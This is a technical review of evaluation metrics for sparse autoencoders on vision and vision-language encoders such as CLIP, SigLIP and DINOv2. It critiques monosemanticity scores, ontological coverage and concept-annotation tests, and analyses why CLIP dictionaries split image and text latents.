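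At equal width, about 90% of the Matryoshka latents for the final embedding scored higher than the neurons, so the improvement doesn't require more units than the layer already had. The best latents of SigLIP and two other encoders also scored far above the best neurons.

The best latent is not representative of the dictionary, though. Even in the deep layers, the average latent scored below 0.2. In the widest SAEs, the best latent reached 1.00 at every layer, but part of this increase is probably due to chance, because an SAE with 64 times as many latents has 64 times as many chances to produce an extreme score. Each latent also fires less often. At layer 22, the average latent is active on about 960 validation images in the BatchTopK SAE of equal width, but on only about 18 in the widest one. Scores based on a few images are noisy, and some latents will score high because they happen to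 be active on a handful of near-duplicates. Noise would also produce more very low scores, and the worst score at this layer did fall, from 0.01 to −0.11.

The average score across all latents improved only up to an expansion factor of 4. For the final embedding, the average Matryoshka latent scored 0.16 at equal width, 0.23 at 4 times the width and 0.13 at 64 times. The wider dictionaries still contained a larger number of high-scoring latents, along with many more low-scoring ones.

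Sparser SAEs had higher scores but worse reconstructions:

| K | R² | Average score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

(The preprint's caption gives an expansion factor of 16 for these SAEs, but the row for K = 20 matches the results it reports for equal width.)

An SAE with K = 1 mostly sorts images into groups, with one latent per group. It has the highest average score in the table, even though it cannot represent a phone and a ruler in the same picture with separate latents. It could use a single latent for all such pictures, and that latent would score well if the pictures looked alike. So an SAE doesn't get a higher score for breaking an image down into parts.

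### Why the formula favours sparse units

A latent is exactly zero on most images, so most image pairs have no weight in its score. After the rescaling, a neuron is zero only on the image where its activation is lowest, so nearly every pair counts toward its score.

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve. Over 50,000 images, the extremes lie about four standard deviations from the mean, so the average image ends up near 0.5 and the vast majority fall between 0.25 and 0.75. A typical pair then has a weight of about 0.25, and the 1.25 billion pairs have a total weight of about 310 million. Suppose also that the 50 images with the highest activations all show parrots. They form 1,225 pairs with a weight of at most 1 each, which is less than one part in 250,000 of the total, so they have practically no influence on the neuron's score. If a latent were active on only those 50 images,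 its score would depend only on how similar they are to each other.

The four earlier images show the same effect on a small scale. A neuron with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots, 0 on the phone and −1 on the ruler is rescaled to (1, 0.9, 0.5, 0) and scores 0.39. If a ReLU first sets the negative value to zero, the score rises to 0.80, even though the neuron's direction hasn't changed.

An identity from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues makes it possible to say what a dense neuron will score. They wanted to compute MS faster, without going through all pairs. Since the image vectors have length 1,

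$$\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}=\tfrac12\Big(\big\|\sum_n\tilde a_n h_n\big\|^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2\Big)$$

and the sum of the weights can be rewritten in the same way. For 65,536 images, this reduced the computing time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. If a unit is active on many images, the terms with $\tilde a_n^2$ are negligible, which leaves

$$\text{MS}\approx\Big\|\frac{\sum_n\tilde a_n h_n}{\sum_n\tilde a_n}\Big\|^2$$

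This is the squared length of a weighted average of the image vectors. The average has length close to 1 when the vectors point the same way, and is shorter when they point in different directions and largely cancel out. A dense neuron gives all images fairly similar weights, so its weighted average is close to the unweighted average over the dataset. Whatever the neuron represents, its score is therefore close to the average similarity between two randomly chosen images.

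The published averages fit this prediction closely. In the preprint's appendix, CLIP's neurons score 0.0135 on average in all five places tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2 as the encoder used to measure similarity, both CLIP's and SigLIP's neurons average 0.48 at every layer. Neurons at different depths of two separately trained models are unlikely to all be equally mixed, so the averages probably reflect the ImageNet images and the encoder used to compare them.

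This problem comes from the formula and doesn't show that neurons are clean. But it means that when 90% of latents beat the neurons, we learn only that those latents respond to images that are more alike than random ones. A fairer comparison would keep the highest 2% of each neuron's activations and set the rest to zero, since about 2% of a latent's activations are nonzero when the SAE is as wide as the layer. An untrained SAE with the same K would be another useful baseline. Pach and colleagues have released the activations on all 50,000 validation images for the units in their user study, so the experiment with neurons would need little computing.

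Density also affects comparisons between SAEs. A latent fires more often when K is larger, and this alone could account for some of the fall in the average score from 0.37 to 0.07.

### The user study

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids, one for each of two units, containing the 16 images that most activated that unit. Participants picked the grid whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority decided. The units were neurons from CLIP's final embedding and latents from three SAEs, two trained on CLIP and one on SigLIP.

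The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, which is hardly better than guessing, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The 82.8% figure is calculated as if all score differences between 0 and 0.9 were equally common, but large differences are rare in practice. In the two CLIP dictionaries used for the study, latents scored 0.19 and 0.23 on average, compared with 0.01 for neurons. When scores differed by 0.1 to 0.3, people agreed with the score in roughly two thirds of the questions. If the same rate holds for comparisons between a latent and a neuron, people would prefer an average latent to an average neuron about two thirds of the time.

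That is a rough estimate, because the published results are grouped by score difference and not by type of unit. But density doesn't affect the grids as it does the score, because each neuron or latent gets 16 images. The study is better evidence than the raw scores that latents are cleaner, though it suggests a much smaller advantage than the difference between 0.01 and 0.8 would. People have also rated latents and neurons from the assistant LLaVA-NeXT.

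### What similarity between images can miss

The participants saw only the strongest activations, and the score also depends mostly on those. A pair of images with activations of 0.2 each has a weight of 0.04, compared with 1 for a pair at the maximum. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe a latent whose top images show polar bears and ice, while images that activate it more weakly include sports and food. It had the 426th-highest score in its dictionary. Using this latent to detect polar bears would require a threshold well above zero.

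They tried to fix such latents by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the SAE when the average MS on a batch is low. After this training, the same latent responded mostly to polar bears and other bears at all activation strengths. A high MS is no longer independent evidence once an SAE has been trained to achieve it, so they also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. Purity rose for every combination of encoder and SAE they tested, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723. But purity has a similar weakness to MS, since a latent's purity can rise just because it fires on fewer images.

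Another problem is that images of a single concept don't always look alike. Daujotas's latent for images containing two of something would score badly, because two dogs and two cars have little else in common. The same goes for the CLIP latent that Stevens and colleagues found for Brazil. DINOv2 had no good counterpart, so a score based on DINOv2 may well treat the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana as dissimilar and the latent as mixed. Participants asked which grid looks more similar might also judge these images dissimilar.

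The latents' lead looks less striking when similarity is measured with CLIP instead. At layer 22, the equal-width BatchTopK latents average 0.60, against 0.48 for neurons. However, CLIP gives even random pairs of images fairly high similarity scores. With CLIP, the latents close 23% of the gap between the neurons' average and the maximum score of 1, compared with only 13% with DINOv2. Raw scores from different encoders therefore aren't comparable.

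MS also scores each unit separately, so it can't detect several latents that represent the same thing. Pach and colleagues checked for this by comparing the top 16 images of about 12,000 latents. Only 16,000 of 75 million pairs of latents, or about 0.02%, had any image in common, which they took as a sign that the concepts were highly unique. But two random sets of 16 images from the training set of about 1.28 million would overlap with a probability of about 16 × 16 / 1.28 million, which is also 0.02%. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training pictures per class, so two latents for parrots could easily have no top images in common. The result rules out large numbers of near-copies, but it does not show that each latent represents a different concept.

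### Ontological coverage

Researchers can also use categories that people have defined, instead of relying on an encoder to judge similarity. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. For example, Pembroke corgis fall under corgis, which fall under dogs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents match groups in this hierarchy.

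Let C be the set of classes that activate a latent, and h the smallest WordNet category that includes all of them. With L(h) as the set of all ImageNet classes in that category, the ontological coverage is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

If a latent fires on three of the four classes in a category, its coverage is 0.75, and if it fires on all four, its coverage is 1. But if it also fires on one unrelated class, the smallest category that includes all five may contain hundreds of classes, and coverage drops almost to zero. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this may give a mostly coherent latent too low a score. Any latent that fires on only one class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so they also report how far up the hierarchy the smallest common category is.

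They trained SAEs on the class tokens of all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model and compared the latents with the model's neurons and with random vectors:

| Units | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is not just due to there being eight times as many latents as neurons. If neurons reached 0.99 as often as latents do, we would expect about 60 neurons to reach it. The comparison between neurons and random vectors is less informative, because at the random vectors' rate we would expect fewer than one neuron to reach 0.99.

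Ninety latents in layer 36 had a coverage of 1 and fired on more than one class. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. These latents are good evidence that an SAE can find categories nobody gave it. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so they also show that an encoder doesn't need language supervision to group some animals and objects the way people do.

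Density remains a problem here, because coverage requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a class activates a unit. Zero is a natural cutoff for latents, but neurons and projections onto random vectors are rarely exactly zero, so their coverage depends on the cutoff chosen. Also, only about one latent in a thousand is successful. Many of the others may represent colours, textures or parts, which do not correspond to branches of WordNet, so low coverage does not prove that a latent is mixed.

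Pach and colleagues ran a related test using the biological classification of species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs from the nature database iNaturalist, with nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they took the 16 top images and measured how deep in the classification the species' common ancestors were. The average depths for the five levels were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later latents were somewhat more specific, but the difference between the first and last levels was less than one taxonomic rank, and the three latents of the first level were more specific than those of the second.

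Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the latents. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP. On artistic renditions of the same objects, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. A linear classifier can combine any number of units, so its accuracy mainly reflects how much useful information the latents keep and is weak evidence of whether each latent is clean.

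### Human annotations and paired images

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) proposed two tests based on images that people had already labeled with attributes, such as a bird's belly pattern. The first checks whether a latent is active on the images that have an attribute and inactive on the others. Any activation above zero counts as active, so if a latent for polar bears also fires weakly on food, every picture of food would lower its score.

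The basic version picks the latent with the highest F1 score for each attribute. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the latent's images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent). But an SAE may split one concept across several latents, so Klotz and colleagues build small groups of latents with Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. This procedure picks the latent that fits best, removes the images that latent covers, and looks for another latent that fits the rest. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score.

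For example, suppose images 1 to 4 show striped bellies. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, and latent B on 3, 4 and 5. Alone, A has an F1 of 0.67 and B has 0.57. The procedure starts with A, which has perfect precision, and then adds B because it covers the remaining two images. Together they are active on images 1 to 5 and have an F1 of 0.89. A third latent that fires on images 1, 2 and 6 would add only a false positive, so the procedure leaves it out.

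The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. This works when each latent covers one kind of the concept, such as the striped bellies of one species. It works less well in an example from Klotz and colleagues, where one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Identifying a striped belly requires both latents to be active, but the group would also count as active for plain bellies and striped wings.

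A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so its best match will look better even if training has achieved nothing. The best MS scores in wide SAEs have the same problem. Klotz and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the result of an untrained SAE with random weights. Of the metrics they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Because their baseline is an untrained SAE and not the original neurons, the test measures whether training helped but doesn't compare latents with neurons.

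A latent can also match an attribute by detecting something that often appears alongside it. If most birds with striped bellies in the dataset sit on branches, a latent for branches may match striped bellies. The second test uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute or object, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. At least one latent matched to stripes should switch on, and those matched to solid bellies should switch off. A latent for branches would not react, because the branch is in both images. Klotz and colleagues average these changes over all pairs and combine them into one number, the TAPAScore.

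Across SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when an attribute changed. This may be because latents in a large dictionary become so specialised that they depend on a combination of attributes, and changing one attribute activates a different set of latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Pach and colleagues' average scores also peaked at a moderate size, but their best scores kept rising, reaching 1.00 in the widest SAEs.

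## Why dictionaries of CLIP's joint space separate images from text

The SAEs in the previous sections learned from images alone. CLIP's joint embedding space also contains text, so an SAE can learn from both. Most latents of such an SAE respond almost only to images or almost only to text, and the same concept often has a separate latent for each. Researchers call this the modality split. For example, one latent may respond to photographs of surfboards and another to captions that mention them, instead of a single latent responding to both.

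### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described the modality gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. They embedded 5,000 images and captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and found that the average image vector $\bar x$ and the average caption vector $\bar y$ were 0.82 apart, a large distance for vectors of length 1.

Each region is also narrow. Two random outputs of CLIP's image encoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and two random outputs of its text encoder 0.51. These numbers also indicate how similar a random image is to a random caption, because

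$$\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2=\bar x\cdot\bar x+\bar y\cdot\bar y-2\,\bar x\cdot\bar y$$

If all the measurements apply to the same embeddings, then 0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.15. The terms on the right are the average similarity among images, the average similarity among captions, and twice the average similarity between images and captions. Two unrelated photographs are therefore much closer to each other (0.47) than a photograph is to an unrelated caption (0.15).

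Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the random weights that both encoders start with. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, even if the inputs are noise, and different random weights produce different cones. CLIP's image and text embeddings therefore start out apart, and training does not bring them together. At CLIP's learned similarity factor, t = 100, moving the image and caption embeddings towards each other increased the loss.

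*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proposes other causes: mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that contain less information than images. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) argues against the last cause with a small example in which two images share one caption. The loss is lowest when all three points coincide, so missing information doesn't create a gap in that example. Random starting weights can't be the whole explanation either. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026), researchers trained two encoders in a way that reduced the gap, but it came back when they switched to the usual contrastive loss. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic account of how the gap emerges.

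The effects of the gap also depend on the task, as *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out. A constant offset between images and texts does no harm when CLIP's text embeddings are used to name latents, but an SAE has to reconstruct it. The SAE has at most one decoder bias, which cannot equal both the average image embedding and the average text embedding. So even if every concept had the same direction in both modalities, we would expect some latents to fire on nearly all images or nearly all texts, to supply the part of the offset that the bias can't.

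### Energy and stability

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed study of such dictionaries in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They studied CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, an autoregressive model (one that learns by predicting its input piece by piece). They used 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions, scaled to length 1. After comparing five kinds of dictionary, they chose BatchTopK SAEs, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the others at the same L0.

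The energy of a latent is its average activation over the dataset, $\mathbb{E}(z_i)$. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on SigLIP2, the 512 latents with the most energy had about 99% of the total.

Energy turned out to matter a lot for whether a latent can be found again. The group trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries with c latents each, they paired up the latents one to one so that the total similarity of the paired directions was as high as possible. Stability is the average similarity under this pairing:

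$$\text{Stability}=\max_{P}\ \frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{P(i)}\big)$$

where $d_i$ is a direction from the first dictionary and $d'_{P(i)}$ is its partner in the second. Two dictionaries with the same directions in a different order have a stability of 1. Over all 4,096 latents, the average stability was only 0.16. With just the 512 highest-energy latents from each run, it was 0.92.

These two figures imply that the rest of the dictionary hardly replicates. If the top 512 latents pair up with each other, they contribute 0.92 × 512/4,096 = 0.115 to the overall average. The other latents then have an average similarity of about 0.05, so they are nearly perpendicular to their partners.

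Papadimitriou and colleagues nevertheless found recognisable concepts among the low-energy latents, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. High-energy latents tended to represent more common ones, such as "red" or "two women". A rare concept contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so one SAE may learn a latent for yaks while another uses its capacity for something else. Finding a yak latent in one SAE is therefore weak evidence about how SigLIP2 represents yaks.

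They also varied the training data in seven steps, from five images per text to five texts per image. With more images, the SAE learned more image latents. But the high-energy latents stayed much the same, so the split among them is not due to an unbalanced training set.

### Modality scores and bridges

To measure the split, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a modality score for each latent:

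$$\text{Modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

A latent with an average activation of 0.9 on images and 0.1 on texts has a score of 0.9. Latents with scores near 1 or 0 are unimodal, and those with scores near 0.5 are bimodal.

In all four models, the scores had large peaks at 0 and 1, with fewer latents around 0.5. When the group weighted each latent by its energy, almost all the weight was on unimodal latents.

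The energy-weighted result probably overstates how much the concepts themselves are split. The paper's SAE has no decoder bias, so its latents have to reproduce the average image and the average text as well as everything specific to an input. In CLIP, the average image vector accounts for roughly half of an image embedding's squared length, given the average similarity of 0.47. The latents that reproduce this vector will be unimodal and have high energy regardless of how CLIP represents a concept such as surfboards. The unweighted scores avoid this problem, but most of the latents they count are unstable.

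A score near 0.5 can also be misleading, because a latent that fires on pictures of dogs and captions about trains would count as bimodal without representing one concept.

If images and texts use different latents, there could still be a systematic relation between them. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such relations with a bridge score for every pair of latents:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big(z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big)\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

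The average runs over matching image-caption pairs. The score is high if latent i tends to be active on an image when latent j is active on its caption, and their directions are similar. For example, an image latent for surfboards might have an activation of 2 on two of four images, and a text latent for surfing might have an activation of 1 on the two matching captions. The average product of their activations is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the bridge score is 0.5.

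Bridges often connected one latent to several. An image latent for surfboards linked to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions, and a text latent for bananas linked to image latents for bananas on a table, in someone's hand, or cut up. These examples suggest that the dictionary's image and text latents divide concepts differently, since a caption can mention a banana without specifying the particular state that a photograph has to show.

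A high bridge score doesn't always indicate a shared meaning, because the score is an average product rather than a correlation, which favors latents that fire on almost everything. If the two latents in the example were active at the same strengths on all four pairs, the score would double to 1, even though neither latent would then carry any information about surfing.

### How TopK can make a neutral latent unimodal

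Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the directions of unimodal latents point from the texts towards the images, or the other way round. They projected all embeddings onto each direction and measured how accurately this separated images from texts, where an accuracy of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

Many high-energy latents had accuracies near 1 and may partly encode the modality itself. But many latents, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, had accuracies near 0.5, so their directions hardly distinguish images from texts. It seems contradictory for such a latent to fire only on images or only on texts.

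The group's explanation is that the SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents, which can turn a small difference between images and texts into an all-or-nothing one. Suppose a latent for dogs receives a score of c + 0.05 on an image and c − 0.05 on a caption, where c measures how much the input is about dogs and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scores range from 0.05 to 1.05 for images and from −0.05 to 0.95 for captions. 90% of inputs fall where the two ranges overlap, and guesses there are right half the time, so even the best cutoff correctly classifies only 55% of inputs as image or caption.

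Now let TopK with k = 1 choose between the dog latent and its strongest rival:

| Rival's score on images | Rival's score on captions | Images with dog latent active | Captions with dog latent active | Modality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55% | 0% | 1 |

If the rival is moderately strong, the dog latent is bimodal. If the rival is strong on all inputs, the dog latent fires only on the most dog-like images, so it becomes unimodal but rare. If the rival is stronger on captions than on images, the dog latent becomes unimodal while still firing on most images. Only this last case could explain unimodal latents with high energy, and it requires something in captions that regularly scores higher than the dog latent.

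Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrated the effect with a diagram but did not test it by changing the selection step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) comes closer to such a test. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method, to pick latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best fits the embedding, subtracts that latent's contribution, then looks for the best fit to the remainder. On COCO images and captions, the modality scores of standard SAEs' latents clustered near 0 and 1. With matching pursuit, the scores were spread much more evenly, with many latents in the middle range.

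The researchers suspect that the early picks account for whatever is specific to images or texts, leaving later picks to represent the content that both share. The flatter modality scores are evidence that the way an SAE selects latents contributes to the split, but the two types of SAE also learned different dictionaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The scores also don't establish that latents with intermediate values represent the same concept in both modalities.

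### One concept with two directions

In June 2026, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, proposed another explanation. They argue that CLIP itself represents a concept with one direction in images and a different one in texts, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. In their model, an image x and its caption y contain the same n concepts with the same strengths $z_1,\dots,z_n$, but the directions can differ:

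$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the image direction of concept i and $\psi_i$ its text direction, both of length 1.

To estimate these directions, they trained separate SAEs on image embeddings and text embeddings. They then had to work out which image latent corresponds to which text latent. Their main method was to correlate activations over matching images and captions. In CLIP, SigLIP2 and two other models, strongly correlated latents tended to have more similar directions, but the directions were rarely close to identical. For instance, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42. (Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.)

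Latents can be active together without representing the same thing, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with COCO's human-annotated object labels. They used the 65 categories with at least 50 images showing the object and 50 captions mentioning it. For each category, they picked the image latent that best distinguished images with the object from images without it, and independently did the same for captions. The mean cosine distance between the two latents' directions was 0.511, an angle of about 61 degrees.

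They also trained one SAE on both modalities and applied the same procedure. The same latent was best for both images and captions in only 16 of the 65 categories. This is more direct evidence of the split than the modality scores, because it tests whether individual concepts have a shared latent, though it also shows that the split is not total.

Part of the distance might come from the SAEs and not from the model, because even two SAEs trained on the same embeddings find somewhat different directions. To measure this, the group trained two SAEs per modality with different seeds and compared latents with an activation correlation of at least 0.6:

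| Latents compared | Mean cosine distance |
| --- | --- |
| Image latents from two runs | 0.168 |
| Text latents from two runs | 0.170 |
| Image latents with text latents | 0.560 |
| Same, if both are among the 10% most stable | 0.34 |
| Same, if both are among the 5% most stable | 0.27 |

Retraining alone produces a distance of about 0.17, well below the 0.56 between modalities. But the distance between modalities halves when only the most stable latents are counted, so some of it is probably estimation error, unless stable latents happen to represent concepts that CLIP aligns unusually well. They might, because Lee and colleagues argue that concepts that are often present contribute more to the similarity between matching images and captions, so CLIP's training may align them more closely.

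An SAE could spread the average image vector over its image latents, so that every image direction contains a piece of it, and do the same with the average text vector. Image and text latents would then look further apart than the concepts are. The seed control can't rule this out, because two runs on images would still learn similar latents. The SAEs' bias terms can absorb the averages, but may not absorb them completely. Removing the direction of the modality gap from all latents and measuring the distances again would test for this error.

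### Why reconstruction favours two latents

Suppose the two directions for a concept really do differ, with cosine similarity ρ. The best single direction for both is halfway between them, and the share of each vector's squared length that it keeps is

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At the mean distance of 0.511, ρ is 0.489, so a shared direction keeps about 74% and loses 26%. With two latents, the SAE can reconstruct both vectors exactly. L0 stays the same, because an image activates one latent and a caption the other. The only cost is an extra place in the dictionary, and the reconstruction loss doesn't penalise that. For the most stable latents, with a distance of 0.27, a shared direction would lose only about 13%, which is a weaker reason to split.

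Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Their Corollary 1 covers SAEs with at least twice as many latents as concepts. As inputs become very sparse, the reconstruction loss approaches its minimum if each concept gets one latent for its image direction and another for its text direction. The loss does not reward the SAE for using the same latent for both.

Their Theorem 1 covers smaller dictionaries, in which some directions must share a latent. The best solution groups the directions that a single vector can represent most accurately. If the concepts are equally strong, these tend to be the directions with the smallest angles between them, whether or not they belong to the same concept. If no two directions lie on the same line, some error remains.

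For example, an SAE might have three latents for four directions: dogs and wolves in images, and dogs and wolves in captions. If the two image directions have a similarity of 0.8, merging them into one latent gives a total squared error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at strength 1. Merging the two dog directions gives 0.511. If every other merge also gives more than 0.2, the SAE will merge dogs with wolves in images and keep dogs in images separate from dogs in captions. So a smaller dictionary isn't a reliable way to get bimodal latents.

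Both results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that concepts occur independently, that the SAE activates one latent per input, and that inputs are so sparse that cases with several concepts at once hardly matter. These assumptions don't fit a COCO photograph of a street, which contains several concepts at once.

Lee and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial embeddings with known directions. The data had 1,024 shared concepts and another 1,024 that occurred in only one modality, and the SAEs had 8,192 latents, more than Corollary 1 requires. A shared SAE still merged image and text directions when they were close but not identical. Training therefore does not always find the solution in the corollary, and we should expect the split mainly for concepts whose image and text directions are far apart.

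The paper also proves that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in images and text. This result is limited because the proof defines a gap as an average similarity below 1 between images and their own captions, and relies on a model in which a caption contains everything in the image. If a caption omits something in the image, such as lighting, or if all images have a constant offset, the similarity falls below 1 even when every shared concept has a single direction.

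### How the two explanations fit together

The thresholding explanation concerns how an SAE selects latents and the heterogeneity explanation concerns the directions in CLIP, so both can be true, and they reinforce each other. Thresholding makes a frequent latent unimodal only if another latent scores higher in the other modality, and separate image and text directions for the same concept produce such a latent. Suppose two latents point along the image and text directions of "dog", which have a similarity of 0.489. On a picture of a dog at strength 1, the image latent scores 1 and the text latent 0.49. On a caption about a dog, the scores are reversed. With k = 1, only the higher-scoring latent fires, so each latent fires only in its own modality.

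This also resolves the apparent contradiction in the classifier test. Both dog directions can be perpendicular to the line between the average image and the average text and still differ in some other way. Neither direction would then be good at telling images from texts in general, but both latents would be unimodal.

Thresholding probably doesn't fully explain the separation. If CLIP used one direction per concept, SAEs trained separately on images and on texts should find similar directions for the same object, with distances close to the 0.17 between two runs. The average distance is 0.56. For the most stable latents it is 0.27, which is weaker evidence but still above 0.17.

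Different directions don't make a split inevitable either. With u as the direction halfway between the two dog directions and v as a direction perpendicular to it, we can write

$$\phi=0.86\,u+0.51\,v,\qquad \psi=0.86\,u-0.51\,v$$

An SAE could use a bimodal latent for u, plus one correction latent for images (v) and another for texts (−v). This reconstructs both vectors exactly, but each input needs two active latents instead of one. Under a fixed limit on active latents, the second displaces another latent. If many concepts needed the same correction, a single correction latent could serve all the concepts in an image, and bimodal latents would require few extra active latents. Neither group reports whether the corrections are similar across concepts, which seems to me one of the more useful things to measure next.

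Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, call a dictionary modality-split if no latent is active for both an image and a text. They prove that if such a dictionary reconstructs a set of matching pairs with K active latents per input, and the two embeddings in each pair have a positive similarity, then another dictionary reconstructs all of them with K + 1 active latents, and in it every image shares at least one latent with its caption. They conclude that the split is partly a bias of SAEs trained only to reconstruct. However, the new dictionary may need one extra latent for every pair, so the theorem doesn't show that a compact dictionary of shared concepts exists.

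The correction latents could also explain the matching pursuit result. An SAE that picks latents one at a time can choose the shared direction u and then correct the remainder, so its modality scores could be flatter even if CLIP's image and text directions differ. How much each cause contributes to the split is still unknown. This matters for attempts to remove the split, which range from adding loss terms to matching the latents of two separate SAEs after training.

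### Modality dominance in CLIP's neurons

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, measured modality preferences in CLIP's own neurons as well as in SAE latents. Their Modality Dominance Score compares the activations within each of M image-caption pairs and averages the results:

$$R(d)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{image},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{image},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{text},i}|}$$

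The dominance score can differ from the modality score. If a latent has activations of 8 on an image and 2 on its caption, then 0 and 1 on the next pair, its dominance score is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. Its modality score is 8/11, or 0.73, because that score gives larger activations more weight. The dominance score is also undefined for pairs where the latent is inactive on both the image and the caption, which is usually the case in a sparse dictionary.

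Yan and colleagues label a unit image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise. These labels are relative to the other units in the same model, so a cross-modal unit doesn't need a score near 0.5. CLIP's neurons covered a range of scores and leaned towards images. An SAE with 1,024 latents, the same as the number of neurons, had the most balanced distribution of the models compared.

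To check the labels, the group set neurons of a larger CLIP model to zero and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier. Removing the 426 image-dominant neurons lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after removing 426 random neurons. Removing the 554 text-dominant neurons lowered accuracy on texts from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. As expected, removing the labeled neurons reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but only by a percentage point or less. The counts are also puzzling, because they leave only 44 cross-modal neurons, while the paper elsewhere describes cross-modal features as the majority.

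### Multimodal latents inside LLaVA-NeXT

The scores so far compare how active a latent is on images and on texts, but they don't measure whether it means the same thing in both. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compares the meanings directly. Its SAE comes from layer 24 of the assistant LLaVA-NeXT rather than from CLIP's joint space, so the modality gap between CLIP's two encoders doesn't apply in the same way.

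For each of the first 5,000 latents, they collected the five samples with the highest average activation on image tokens and the five with the highest on text tokens. A larger LLaVA model wrote one description of what the images had in common and another for the texts. They counted the latent as multimodal if the two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 under both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description fitted its samples better.

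This produced 2,291 textual latents, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, such as a latent for breakfast food. Multimodal latents were about 5% of those with a label. The number of multimodal latents depends heavily on the similarity cutoff. Of 249 latents compared, 223 passed at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. A cutoff of 0.7 is fairly lenient for CLIP, whose text encoder gives random captions an average similarity of about 0.5.

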